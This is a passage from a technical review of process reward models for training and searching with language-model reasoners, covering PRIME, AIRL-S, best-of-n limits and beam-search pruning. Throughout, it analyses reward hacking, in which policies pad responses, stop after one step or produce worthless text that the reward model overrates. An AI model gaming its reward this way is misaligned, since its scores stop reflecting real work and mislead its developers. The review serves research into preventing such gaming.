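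Explanations didn't prevent the splitting either. When Rahman and colleagues gave credit only to steps whose verdict matched that of the whole solution, responses became so long that the PRM had trouble checking them and marked few steps as wrong.

*ScalePRM* shows that a generative PRM can be a useful reward under strict format rules, but not that reasoning before scoring makes it resistant to hacking. The rules block tricks that the researchers had already seen, and a policy may find others. The researchers suggest updating the PRM alongside the policy.

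## The view that the fault lies in keeping the model fixed

A fixed PRM can be accurate when training starts and inaccurate a few hundred steps later, because by then the policy produces different responses. If this is the problem, the remedy is to keep training the PRM on the policy's latest responses. *DeepSeekMath* did this for two rounds, though DeepSeek's researchers later complained about the resources retraining takes.

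Experiments mostly support updating the model, provided the new labels separate right answers from wrong ones. Most of these methods use an answer key to tell them apart, so some of the improvement that their developers attribute to the updates may come from the key.

### How training makes an accurate PRM inaccurate

In the earlier example, a PRM scores responses only on whether they end with a check. Among the original policy's responses, 82% of those with a check are right, compared with 11% of those without one, so the accurate scores are 0.82 and 0.11. Training on these scores teaches the policy to add a check to every response. If only half of its responses are then right, the accurate score for a response with a check falls to 0.50, but the fixed PRM still gives 0.82. Researchers call this kind of change in the policy's responses distribution shift. A PRM retrained on the new responses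 would give all of them 0.50, so adding a check would no longer raise the score.

In best-of-n reranking the policy never changes, so a PRM trained on that policy's responses stays accurate. Often the PRM was trained on another model's responses, but this seems to do limited harm. In *AIRL-S*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on a Qwen policy's responses and used it to choose among 64 responses from a weaker Mistral policy. The PRM's choices were correct on 46.6% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 42.2% to 44.2% for three other PRMs. Training the policy against a PRM is probably more dangerous than using the PRM with a different policy, because training moves the policy towards whatever the PRM overrates.

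One precaution is to limit how far the policy can move between updates. *DeepSeekMath* and *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) both use a penalty for this. The second paper covers language models that act over many turns. Each round of its method trains a new PRM on the current policy's behaviour, then trains the policy on the PRM's scores. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting from the previous round's policy, because the PRM may be less accurate on behaviour far from that policy's.

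### PRIME and implicit process rewards

The main obstacle to frequent updates is the effort of labeling steps. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that rollout labels take about ten times as many responses as outcome labels. The paper's method, PRIME, needs only outcome labels and uses an implicit PRM, a design from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024).

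An implicit PRM consists of two copies of a language model. The reference copy stays fixed, and the other copy trains on checked answers. The reward for a token y_t is

r(y_t) = β log [ π_φ(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text) ],

where π_φ and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained copy and the reference copy give to the token, and β is a scale factor (0.05 in PRIME). The reward is positive if training has made the token more likely.

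Suppose the reference copy gives a probability of 0.30 to the 7 in the false step 5x = 6x − 7, and the trained copy gives it 0.03. The reward for the 7 is 0.05 × log 0.1 = −0.115. If training has raised the probability of the 14 in the correct step from 0.60 to 0.90, the reward for the 14 is +0.020.

No one has to label these tokens. The training procedure adds up the rewards over a response, and a sigmoid turns the total into an estimated probability that the final answer is right. Training adjusts the copy so that this estimate matches the result of the answer check. Lowering the estimate for a wrong response requires making some of its tokens less likely. Right and wrong responses share many tokens, and the increases and decreases on those tokens partly cancel, so the largest changes should fall on tokens that occur mainly in one kind of response. *Free Process Rewards without Process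 Labels* reports that adding step labels from MATH-SHEPHERD brought no further improvement.

In theory, the running total of the token rewards at any point estimates how well the reference model would do if it continued from there, with extra weight on its best continuations. Each token's reward is the change in this estimate, much like the progress that Setlur and colleagues reward.

A round of PRIME works like this:

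1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers.
2. The algorithm drops problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The implicit PRM scores every token of the remaining responses.
4. The implicit PRM trains on the same responses, with the answer checks as labels.
5. The algorithm computes one advantage from the token rewards and another from the answer checks, each with its own baseline, and adds them.
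6. The policy trains on the combined advantage.

PRIME adds up token rewards. Before it subtracts the baseline, the intermediate values cancel, as they do with progress rewards. A filler token that doesn't change the estimate therefore adds nothing to the sum, whereas summing ordinary step scores rewards padding.

Cui and colleagues point out that this is a form of potential-based reward shaping, which can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. But that guarantee requires the final total to be the same for every response, and in PRIME the final total is the implicit PRM's score for the whole response. A wrong response with a high score would earn extra reward until an update lowered the score.

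### PRIME with a frozen and an updated PRM

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B and then trained it with RLOO, once on checked answers alone and once with PRIME. After 240 steps, the model averaged 36.9% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks with checked answers alone and 41.0% with PRIME. The two runs tied on AIME 2024, the smallest mathematics benchmark, and PRIME led on the other six, so the result doesn't depend on a few problems. PRIME also led with other algorithms, by 1.7 points with GRPO, 1.8 with REINFORCE (a simpler method) and 3.6 with PPO.

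PRIME reached the same training reward as training with checked answers alone in 40% of the steps, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, which is 28% longer (the paper's text gives 24%), so PRIME needed about half the total time to reach the same reward. In a run with a model that writes long responses, the extra time was about 18%. These results partly answer DeepSeek's complaint about the resources required, at least for PRMs that don't need step labels.

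These results don't isolate the effect of updating, because the comparison run had no PRM. For a closer test, the researchers trained an implicit PRM in advance on 500,000 responses from Llama and Qwen models, then used it in two runs, frozen in one and updated in the other. In both runs, the policy's reward also included a check of its answers. They measured the PRM's accuracy by how often it scored a right response above a wrong one. The frozen PRM started with high accuracy and gradually got worse, while the updated PRM improved. The policy also did better with the updated PRM, though the paper shows this only as curves.

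An implicit PRM with no advance training did better still. It started as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, so all its token rewards were zero until the first update. Cui and colleagues suggest that it did well because it learned only from the policy's own responses. The reward model's size made little difference. A 7B policy averaged 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% when trained with reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

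The frozen run is direct evidence that a PRM becomes less accurate as the policy changes. It doesn't show that updating the PRM prevents a collapse, because the researchers report no collapse in the frozen run either. Other PRMs may also become outdated more slowly than this one. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that implicit token rewards often generalise poorly beyond their training data.

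Updates don't have to be immediate, however. PRIME normally scores each batch before it updates the PRM on that batch. When the researchers scored the batch again after the update, the PRM was more accurate but the policy's training reward was about the same.

### AIRL-S and a reward that falls with repetition

Jin and colleagues use adversarial training, in which the reward model and the policy learn against each other. They keep a store of the policy's correct responses and add new ones as training goes on. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish steps in this store from steps that the current policy has just written. For each step it computes

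D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π),

where f is a learned score and π is the probability that the current policy would write the step. The reward is log[D / (1 − D)], which simplifies to f − log π.

A step therefore gets a higher reward if it is typical of correct responses and the policy rarely writes it. If the probability of a short step rises from 0.5 to 0.99 while f stays the same, its reward falls by 0.68. The reward for a trick should fall as the policy repeats it, and f should also fall if the trick seldom appears in correct responses.

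The policy trains on a weighted mix of this reward and a reward from checking answers. After training, the same reward model guides best-of-n reranking, beam search or MCTS. The next table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC (another set of competition problems) and 500 MATH problems. All runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Reward model | Single response | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-SHEPHERD PRM, fixed | 46.9% | 53.3% |
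| Open PRM based on Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | 50.7% | 57.6% |
| PRIME | 50.2% | 55.6% |
| AIRL-S | 55.3% | 61.3% |

AIRL-S beats PRIME by an average of 5.1 points across three benchmarks on single responses. About two thirds of that lead comes from AIME 2024, where the difference is three problems out of 30. On the other two benchmarks, the average lead is 2.7 points.

The fixed Llama-based PRM did about as well as PRIME, which counts against the idea that a fixed PRM must fail. But Jin and colleagues don't say whether the runs with fixed PRMs also used checked answers.

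They also varied the weight of the learned reward. At a weight of 0 the policy trains only on checked answers, and at 1 only on the learned reward. MBPP is a set of basic programming tasks.

| Weight of learned reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.6% | 79.4% | 80.2% | 79.8% | 79.4% |
| AMC | 54.2% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 57.8% |
| MBPP | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 81.8% | 80.7% |

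The equal mix did better than either reward alone on all three benchmarks, but it beat the learned reward by only four problems on MATH and one on AMC, so in mathematics checked answers added little once the policy had the learned reward. Training on the learned reward alone also worked without collapsing, unlike training on the fixed PRMs in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The learned reward still depended on an answer key, because the store contained only correct responses.

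### Rewards from expert demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to worked solutions from people or strong models. The positive examples for their reward model are the expert solutions and any of the policy's responses that reach the same answer. The negative examples are the policy's other responses and expert solutions with errors deliberately added. After a warm-up, they update the reward model three times for each policy update.

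The researchers tested three language models on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions and a broad set of exam questions. For each combination of model and question set, they trained one reward model to score only the last token, one to score every 15th token and one to score every token. When these reward models were used to choose the best of 16 responses, they beat a random choice in 26 of the 27 settings. But a random choice is a weak baseline, and majority voting became more competitive as the number of responses grew.

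The training results were less consistent. With the best of the three versions chosen for each combination, training on the learned reward beat fine-tuning on the expert solutions in seven of nine combinations. Training on checked answers beat all three versions in all nine.

The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. Fine-tuning on the expert solutions gave 70.1%, and training on checked answers gave 89.0%.

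| Tokens that the reward model scores | Single response after training | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| Every 15th token | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| Every token | 38.4% | 55.7% |

The reward model that scored every token was by far the worst for training, yet it produced the largest gain in reranking. Some of that gain was possible only because the policy trained with it gave so many wrong answers, but the reward model could still identify many right answers from that policy.

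Updating the reward model didn't prevent this failure, and neither did comparing answers with the expert's. Summing scores can't explain it either, because the method averages them over the response and gives every token the same advantage. Fanconi and colleagues think that scoring every token amplifies the reward model's mistakes. In some runs on another dataset, the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy.

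### Updating compared with checking answers

Gadetsky and colleagues point out that implicit PRMs still depend on known answers. PRIME uses the answer check twice, as part of the policy's reward and as the label for training the PRM. One could therefore object that the answer check prevents reward hacking and that updating the PRM matters little. Cheng and colleagues, for example, kept the PRM fixed and checked answers for 10% of the problems, and their main run stayed stable.

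The experiments so far allow a partial test of this objection:

| Run | PRM updated? | Answer check in the policy's reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summed scores | No | Yes | Collapsed |
| Cheng and colleagues, minimum score | No | No | Collapsed |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, unsupervised PRM | No | No | Two of three policies stable |
| Cui and colleagues, frozen PRM | No | Yes | No reported collapse, but worse than with updates |
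| Jin and colleagues, learned reward only | Yes | No | Improved |
| Fanconi and colleagues, scores for every token on GSM8K | Yes | No | 38.4% accuracy |

Including checked answers in the policy's reward is not enough to prevent collapse, since Gao and colleagues' policy collapsed even with them included. It may not be necessary either, because Jin and colleagues trained successfully on the learned reward alone. Their result is the best evidence against the objection, though they still used the answer key to decide which responses entered their store.

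Fanconi and colleagues tested what happens when the reward model keeps updating but no longer learns which answers are right. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with scores for every 15th token. The policy reached 56% accuracy when the reward model compared the policy's answers with the expert's, but only 31% without that comparison. The correlation between reward and correctness was 0.47 with the comparison and 0.18 without it.

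This is good evidence that updating the reward model requires some information about outcomes. Whether the policy exploited the reward in the weaker run is less clear. Without the comparison, the reward model was also a worse reranker, adding 4 points instead of 8, so it may have been uninformative rather than exploited.

The results from Gadetsky and colleagues also limit how much distribution shift can explain. Two of their policies collapsed only with the supervised PRM. Both PRMs were fixed and had learned from the same responses, so a mismatch with the policy can't explain the difference.

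A cleaner test of updating a PRM would train a policy on that PRM's scores alone, once with the PRM frozen and once with it updated during training. Cui and colleagues also used checked answers in both of their runs, and Jin and colleagues report no run with their own reward model frozen.

Whether an update removes an exploit depends on the new labels. If a policy writes only "Thank you.", PRIME labels the response wrong because it contains no correct answer, and the next update should lower the response's score. A correctness-type PRM could keep rewarding the same response even after an update with accurate labels, because the response contains no error. Updating is therefore most reliable for problems with known answers, where developers could also train the policy on the answer check alone.

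## Does search exploit a process reward model as training does?

The collapses described so far happened in training, where the policy changes. Reranking and guided search also select for high PRM scores, so they sometimes return responses that the PRM scores too highly. Some of these responses look much like the ones that policies learn to write in training.

If search and training differ only in how strongly they optimize the PRM's score, a PRM that works for reranking 16 responses could fail with a large enough pool, and a short enough training run could be safe. The evidence mostly points to optimization strength as the difference, and guided search can optimize the score much more strongly than best-of-n reranking. But whatever the strength, training carries a successful trick over to the next problem, while search starts each problem from the same policy.

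### How far each method can move from the policy

Researchers usually measure the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's original responses and those after selection or training. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of each new response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new responses and measured in nats. For example, a policy that used to write a particular response 1% of the time and now writes only that response has moved log 100 = 4.6 nats.

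Best-of-n reranking can move at most

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

nats. To see why, give each response a rank u, the share of the policy's responses that score lower. Before selection, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A response wins if the n − 1 others all rank below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that factor among the winners is log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n), which is the formula above. Ties between responses can only make the movement smaller. The factor also never exceeds n, so choosing from 16 responses makes any given response at most 16 times as likely.

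| Responses per problem | 8 | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible movement (nats) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 10.0 |

Each doubling of a large pool doubles the compute and adds about 0.7 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. Lightman and colleagues' pool of 1,860 responses, among the largest in the PRM literature, reaches about 6.5 nats.

Training has no such limit unless developers impose one, because each update starts from the policy the previous update produced. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that, without a drift penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

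Each step of guided search can shift the output distribution by a limited amount, and these limits add up over a response. If a search samples 16 candidates for every step and keeps the best one, each choice can shift the distribution by up to 1.8 nats of KL divergence, so a ten-step response can shift by up to 18 nats. Best-of-n reranking would need about 250 million complete responses to shift it that far.

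### A rare exploit in a pool and in a training run

Suppose that one response in 100,000 is worthless but gets a higher score than any other. A pool of 1,024 responses contains it about 1% of the time, so reranking loses about one problem in a hundred to it. A training run of 500 steps with 512 samples each draws 256,000 responses. The chance that it meets the exploit at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^256,000 ≈ 92%.

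This assumes that the samples are independent and that the exploit's probability stays constant until it is first found. Neither assumption holds exactly in real training, because responses to the same problem resemble one another and earlier updates can make the exploit more or less likely.

Reranking can also select the exploit if it samples enough responses. If one response in 100,000 contains the exploit, a test of 500 problems with 1,024 responses each should produce about five exploits among its 512,000 responses. These would spoil at most about five answers, whereas training reinforces the exploit once it is found. If the updates kept doubling the exploit's odds, 17 doublings would raise its frequency from one response in 100,000 to more than half of all responses. Best-of-n reranking would need about 69,000 responses per problem to return the exploit half the time.

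Training also reinforces exploits that best-of-N search would almost never select. Best-of-N search selects only the highest-scoring response, whereas GRPO and RLOO reinforce any response that scores above its group's average. A worthless response that outscores 80% of the policy's normal responses has almost no chance of being the best of 1,024, but GRPO and RLOO will usually reinforce it when it is sampled.

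Guided search can build an exploit one step at a time. Suppose an exploit takes three unusual steps and the policy writes each one time in 50, so it writes the whole exploit one time in 125,000. Choosing the best of 16 complete responses returns the exploit about 0.013% of the time. A search that samples 16 candidates for every step finds the first unusual step 28% of the time. If the PRM gives each of the three steps the top score, the search completes the exploit about 2% of the time, roughly 160 times as often as choosing among complete responses.

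### Over-optimization curves for reranking and training

The classic comparison of optimization pressure from search and from training is older than most work on PRMs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models that give one score to a whole response, for general instructions rather than mathematics. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of the true preferences. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against a proxy, with best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

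With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the damage, and both vary by method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization.

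At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-n and also did less damage. This doesn't establish that training is safer, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare different methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and these changes also add to the divergence. So the 5.9 nats of a large pool show that reranking has a limit, but not when the same harm would occur in a training run.

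When the researchers instead compared the methods at the same proxy score, their curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold score at first, and later reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. This is some of the best evidence that the two uses differ mainly in degree, though it covers only outcome-level reward models. These experiments showed nothing like the collapse that Cheng and colleagues saw after 25 training steps on summed step scores. Outcome-level models give each response a single score, so a policy can't collect more step scores by adding reasoning steps.

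The study also helps explain why true quality falls at all. If a score is true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better. Harder selection would then raise true quality by less than it raises the score, but would still raise it. A decline therefore requires another kind of error, which the researchers attribute mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. Both reranking and training can reach such responses.

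How much pressure a reward model withstands also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the method may use. Once K passes log M, more optimization can't be expected to help and may do harm. Doubling the useful K takes the square of the original amount of data. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely, both for best-of-n and for a method that shifts the policy's probabilities towards high-scoring responses. These were again scores for whole responses, so the formula gives no safe number of training steps for a PRM.

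### Reranking from larger and more varied pools

A larger pool of responses gives a reranker more wrong ones to overrate. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, looked for this effect with an ORM and with a PRM from Skywork. As the number of samples grew, the reward models more often replaced a correct choice with an incorrect one, and majority voting did this less.

They also took the highest-scoring wrong response to each question and counted how many samples shared its answer. For most questions the count was below five. The researchers conclude that reward models have trouble with rare errors because their training pairs seldom include them. The count alone is weak support for this, since wrong answers tend to differ from one another and the top-scoring one would often be rare even if scores were unrelated to rarity. The results for sampling temperature, which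 controls how varied the responses are, fit the explanation better. At higher temperatures best-of-n got steadily worse, while majority voting and the share of questions with at least one correct response stayed about the same over most of the range.

Best-of-n did worse than majority voting on easy questions and better on hard ones. The result on easy questions follows partly from how "easy" was defined. The easiest questions were those the policy got right at least nine times out of ten, so a majority vote would almost always be right, and a reward model that overruled it would almost always introduce an error.

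The effect of search on MATH accuracy depends considerably on the policy. All reranking and MCTS figures are for the Skywork PRM.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 46% | 38% |
| Majority vote | 64% | 57% |
| Best-of-n | 61% | 62% |
| Weighted best-of-n | 60% | 62% |
| MCTS | 71% | 57% |
| Beam search | 73% | 56% |

Both kinds of guided search beat best-of-n by at least 10 points with the Qwen policy but lost to it by 5 or 6 points with the Llama policy. The PRM comes from a Qwen model, which may make it better at judging a Qwen policy's unfinished responses, but the experiment doesn't test that. Weighted best-of-n, which should protect against a single overrated response, was no better than the plain version.

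### Guided search finds the same tricks as training

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with weighted best-of-n on MATH, with budgets of up to 256 responses. Beam search was clearly better with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up worse than best-of-n.

Some of the solutions that the search returned ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. In training, the policies of Gao, Xu and colleagues learned to pad their responses, and those of Cheng and colleagues learned to stop after a single step. A strong enough search therefore finds the same two exploits without any change to the policy's weights.

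The harm depended on how hard the problem was. The researchers divided the problems into five levels by how often the policy solved them.

- On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n didn't.
- On the next two levels, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n.
- On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues suggest that on easy problems the PRM's judgements are mostly right, so a stronger search mainly amplifies its mistakes. On harder problems the policy seldom writes a correct response unaided, so guidance is worth the risk. Choosing the method by difficulty nearly beat best-of-n with a quarter of the samples (such as 16 instead of 64). The result on easy problems is stronger than the one in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, because it shows a method getting worse with more computation, not just losing to a vote that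 is almost always right.

Lookahead search generally did worst. The researchers attribute this partly to exploitation, since lookahead search optimizes the PRM's score most strongly. But looking three steps ahead also quadruples the compute, so with a budget of 256 the search can follow only 64 partial responses, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from exploitation.

Best-of-n was enough to exploit their first PRM, which they trained on the human labels in PRM800K. They suspect that the labels didn't transfer because GPT-4 had written the responses in the dataset, while their policy was a PaLM 2 model. The labels can't be the only cause, since Cheng and colleagues' PRM learned from the same dataset and chose well among 1,024 responses.

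*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a steady decline with another PRM trained on PRM800K, using Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct as the policy. The paper calls its method best-of-n, but with a PRM, the method selects one of N candidates at each step, so it is a guided search that keeps a single path. The ORM selects among complete responses.

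| Candidates (N) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 62.2% | 67.7% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| PRM | 70.0% | 64.4% | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.7% |
| Hierarchical reward model | 72.2% | 71.1% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The hierarchical reward model learns from single steps and from pairs of neighbouring steps, so it can give credit when the second step corrects an error in the first. During search, it still scores one step at a time. Its results suggest that more candidates need not hurt performance if the scorer is better.

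Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/90, apart from rounding, which suggests a test set of 90 problems. The PRM's fall from 70.0% to 57.7% would then be a difference of only 11 problems. The decline didn't recur with PRMs trained on automatic labels from MCTS. When one of these guided a 72B Qwen model, accuracy rose from 23.3% with two candidates to 70.0% with 512. But that run started from a much lower accuracy, so the labels aren't the only difference between the two runs.

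Coding agents show a related problem when they search for programs that pass a visible set of tests. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), more search steps didn't close the gap between performance on the visible tests and on hidden ones, and sometimes widened it.

### Pruning removes correct responses for good

Guided search can also fail without exploiting the reward model, by dropping unfinished responses that would have ended correctly. This risk builds up over rounds. If a search had a 95% chance of keeping at least one promising response in each round, independently of the other rounds, it would have only about a 60% chance of still having one after ten rounds.

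Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They compared beam search with independently generating the same number of complete responses, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct response. The table gives beam search's coverage on MATH minus that of independent generation, in percentage points. DeepSeekMath 7B generated the responses, and a PRM trained on MATH-SHEPHERD's labels guided the search.

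| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 response | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| 32 responses | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The search helps at every difficulty level when it produces one response, but with 32 responses it does much worse than independent sampling, especially on harder problems. Snell and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with beam search hurting on easy problems and helping on fairly hard ones. The two results are compatible because coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 responses is right, while Snell and colleagues had to pick one answer. On a hard problem, independent sampling may produce a single correct response that counts toward coverage but that a reranker would miss.

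A loss of coverage also doesn't prove that the search exploited the PRM. Responses that survive a beam search share many early steps, so even random pruning would leave less variety. Yu and colleagues therefore looked at the first pruning decision alone. They called a partial response valid if at least one of 16 continuations reached the right answer (one of four on GSM8K). As the number of candidates rose to 256, more problems had a valid candidate, but the share of problems in which a valid candidate survived pruning hardly rose, levelled off or fell.

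They also traced where complete searches went wrong, using a value-type scorer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had valid paths but dropped them all. In the rest, the policy at some point failed to write any valid continuation. This agrees with DeepSeek's experience that the value model limited MCTS.

A theory of how wide a beam should be comes from Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. They assume that each round has one correct candidate and n − 1 wrong ones. The correct one is better by Δ, and random noise of size σ affects every score. The best score among the wrong candidates then rises with n by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), purely by luck. It overtakes the correct candidate's average score once n exceeds

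n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

The largest useful pool is about 16 candidates when Δ is 2.33 times σ and about 91 when Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the PRM allows a much wider search.

This result depends heavily on assuming that only one candidate is correct. If a fixed share of the candidates were correct, a larger pool would also contain more correct ones, and purely random noise of this kind would slow the gains but never reverse them. The formula is therefore more plausible for hard steps that the policy rarely gets right than for easy ones, where Snell and colleagues saw the decline.

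Dalal and colleagues' experiments show at least that the scorer matters. They ran beam search on nearly 6,000 questions in ten subjects, with beams of up to four paths and 16 candidates per round. When they selected steps with MATH-SHEPHERD's PRM, three policies gained 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points over a single response. Selecting by the probability the policy assigned to the text left one policy level and lowered the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 points. The PRM still helped at the widest beam they tried, so they did not reach the width at which their theory predicts harm.

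Another way to limit the damage is to prune without the reward model. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a beam search that prunes by the policy's token probabilities, estimated from sampled continuations, and applies the reward model only to complete responses. The reward model's errors then can't remove an unfinished path, though the policy's errors still can.

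### Where the 90% figure comes from

The common claim that tree search needs a scorer with at least 90% accuracy to be worth using comes from experiments that didn't involve a PRM, in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey, repeats the claim but limits it to those experiments.

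Chen and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta, write database queries and short Python programs for GSM8K problems. They simulated the scorer so they could control its accuracy. The scorer had access to the right result and gave a truthful score with probability τ. Otherwise it gave the reverse, so a completely wrong program got a perfect score. With τ at 0.8 or below, tree search did worse than reranking. At 0.9, tree search jumped in accuracy and began to beat the simpler methods.

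The design of the search helps explain the jump. The search scored a partial program by completing it several times and taking the highest score among the completions. If five completions are all wrong, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score by mistake is 67% with τ = 0.8 and 41% with τ = 0.9. Averaging the scores instead would make a single mistake less harmful, and the threshold might then be lower.

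With real language models as scorers, tree search brought negligible gains and took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods. GPT-4-Turbo could tell a correct program from a wrong one 93.8% of the time on GSM8K, but only about 76% on database queries.

The 90% figure therefore doesn't carry over directly to PRMs, which score the unfinished text itself. It could be too strict, since beam search with a PRM beat best-of-n at small budgets in Snell and colleagues' experiments, and there is no sign that their PRM was that accurate. It could also be too lenient, because the simulated scorer made its mistakes at random, while a PRM that overrates a certain kind of step will do so every time the search comes across one. Even if a PRM is right about 95% of ordinary steps, a wide search could still select steps from the 5% it misjudges.

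## Do step rewards add anything when the final answer can be checked?

Reward hacking may not be the only reason developers of reasoning models stopped training on step scores. DeepSeek's researchers also found that the benefits were small relative to the extra computation. If a policy already learns most of what it can from a final-answer check that takes little computation, developers have little reason to use a PRM, even one that no policy could exploit.

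Some evidence suggests that step rewards mainly speed up training when a program can check the answer and the policy sometimes gets it right. They could help more when the policy almost never succeeds. Proofs have no final answer to check, so developers need some other reward for them.

### Why one result per response may be too little

An answer check gives at most one bit of information per response, however long the response is, and less when the result is predictable. For a policy that is right 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. The blogger nrehiew, in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, calls this a common argument against outcome rewards. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares training on outcomes to learning chess without a coach, where the player finds out who won each game but not which moves decided it.

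An outcome reward doesn't identify which steps were wrong, so the policy needs more samples to learn this. Suppose that a solution has ten steps, that the policy gets each one right 90% of the time, and that any mistake makes the final answer wrong. A correct third step is then penalized 61% of the time because another step fails. Over many responses the updates still favour the correct step, since a wrong third step never leads to a right answer. Accurate step scores would favour it from the first response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents PRMs as a way to reduce this variance in the training signal, but warns that a policy may learn to sound correct if the PRM rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones.

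An outcome reward sometimes gives no feedback. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 responses contain no right answer, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. A PRM could still give higher scores to the better failed responses.

Robotics provides some evidence for this argument. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, trained a discriminator to distinguish steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones. They added its output to the outcome reward:

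reward = outcome + λ · clip( log[ f / (1 − f) ] )

Here f is the estimated probability that a step comes from a successful attempt, λ sets the weight of this term, and the clipping limits the reward for any one step. Fine-tuning a large robot control model was about twice as fast with this reward as with the outcome alone. In many cases the robots also learned tasks that they failed to learn with the outcome reward.

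Tsao and colleagues prove that, when actions have predictable results, the best policy under their reward is also best under the outcome reward. The proof uses exact counts of past steps, but the practical method uses a learned discriminator, which can make mistakes.

### Comparing responses already assigns some credit

GRPO can identify which steps matter by comparing the outcomes of whole responses, without scoring the steps themselves. In the algebra example, the outcome reward alone makes the correct second step more likely and the false one less likely. Similarly, a strategy that succeeds more often than the others gets more positive updates. Comparing outcomes is less precise for long responses because they differ in many places at once.

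Scoring steps also takes computation, but it can save more than it uses. PRIME reached the same training reward as training on checked answers alone in about half the time, and Cheng and colleagues matched the accuracy of training on checked answers on one benchmark with about 30% of the training steps. These results weaken DeepSeek's argument about the extra computation, at least for PRMs that need no new step labels.

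These results are weaker evidence that step rewards raise the accuracy a policy can eventually reach. PRIME was ahead after 240 training steps, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400, and training that rewarded only the final answer might have caught up in a run that long.

### How much information a final result contains

Outcome rewards may contain nearly as much usable information as step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed set of N responses for which only the total reward R is known. They assume that each total is the sum of H unseen step rewards. To recover these, they choose the reward function r̂ that minimises

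Σ ( r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H − R )²

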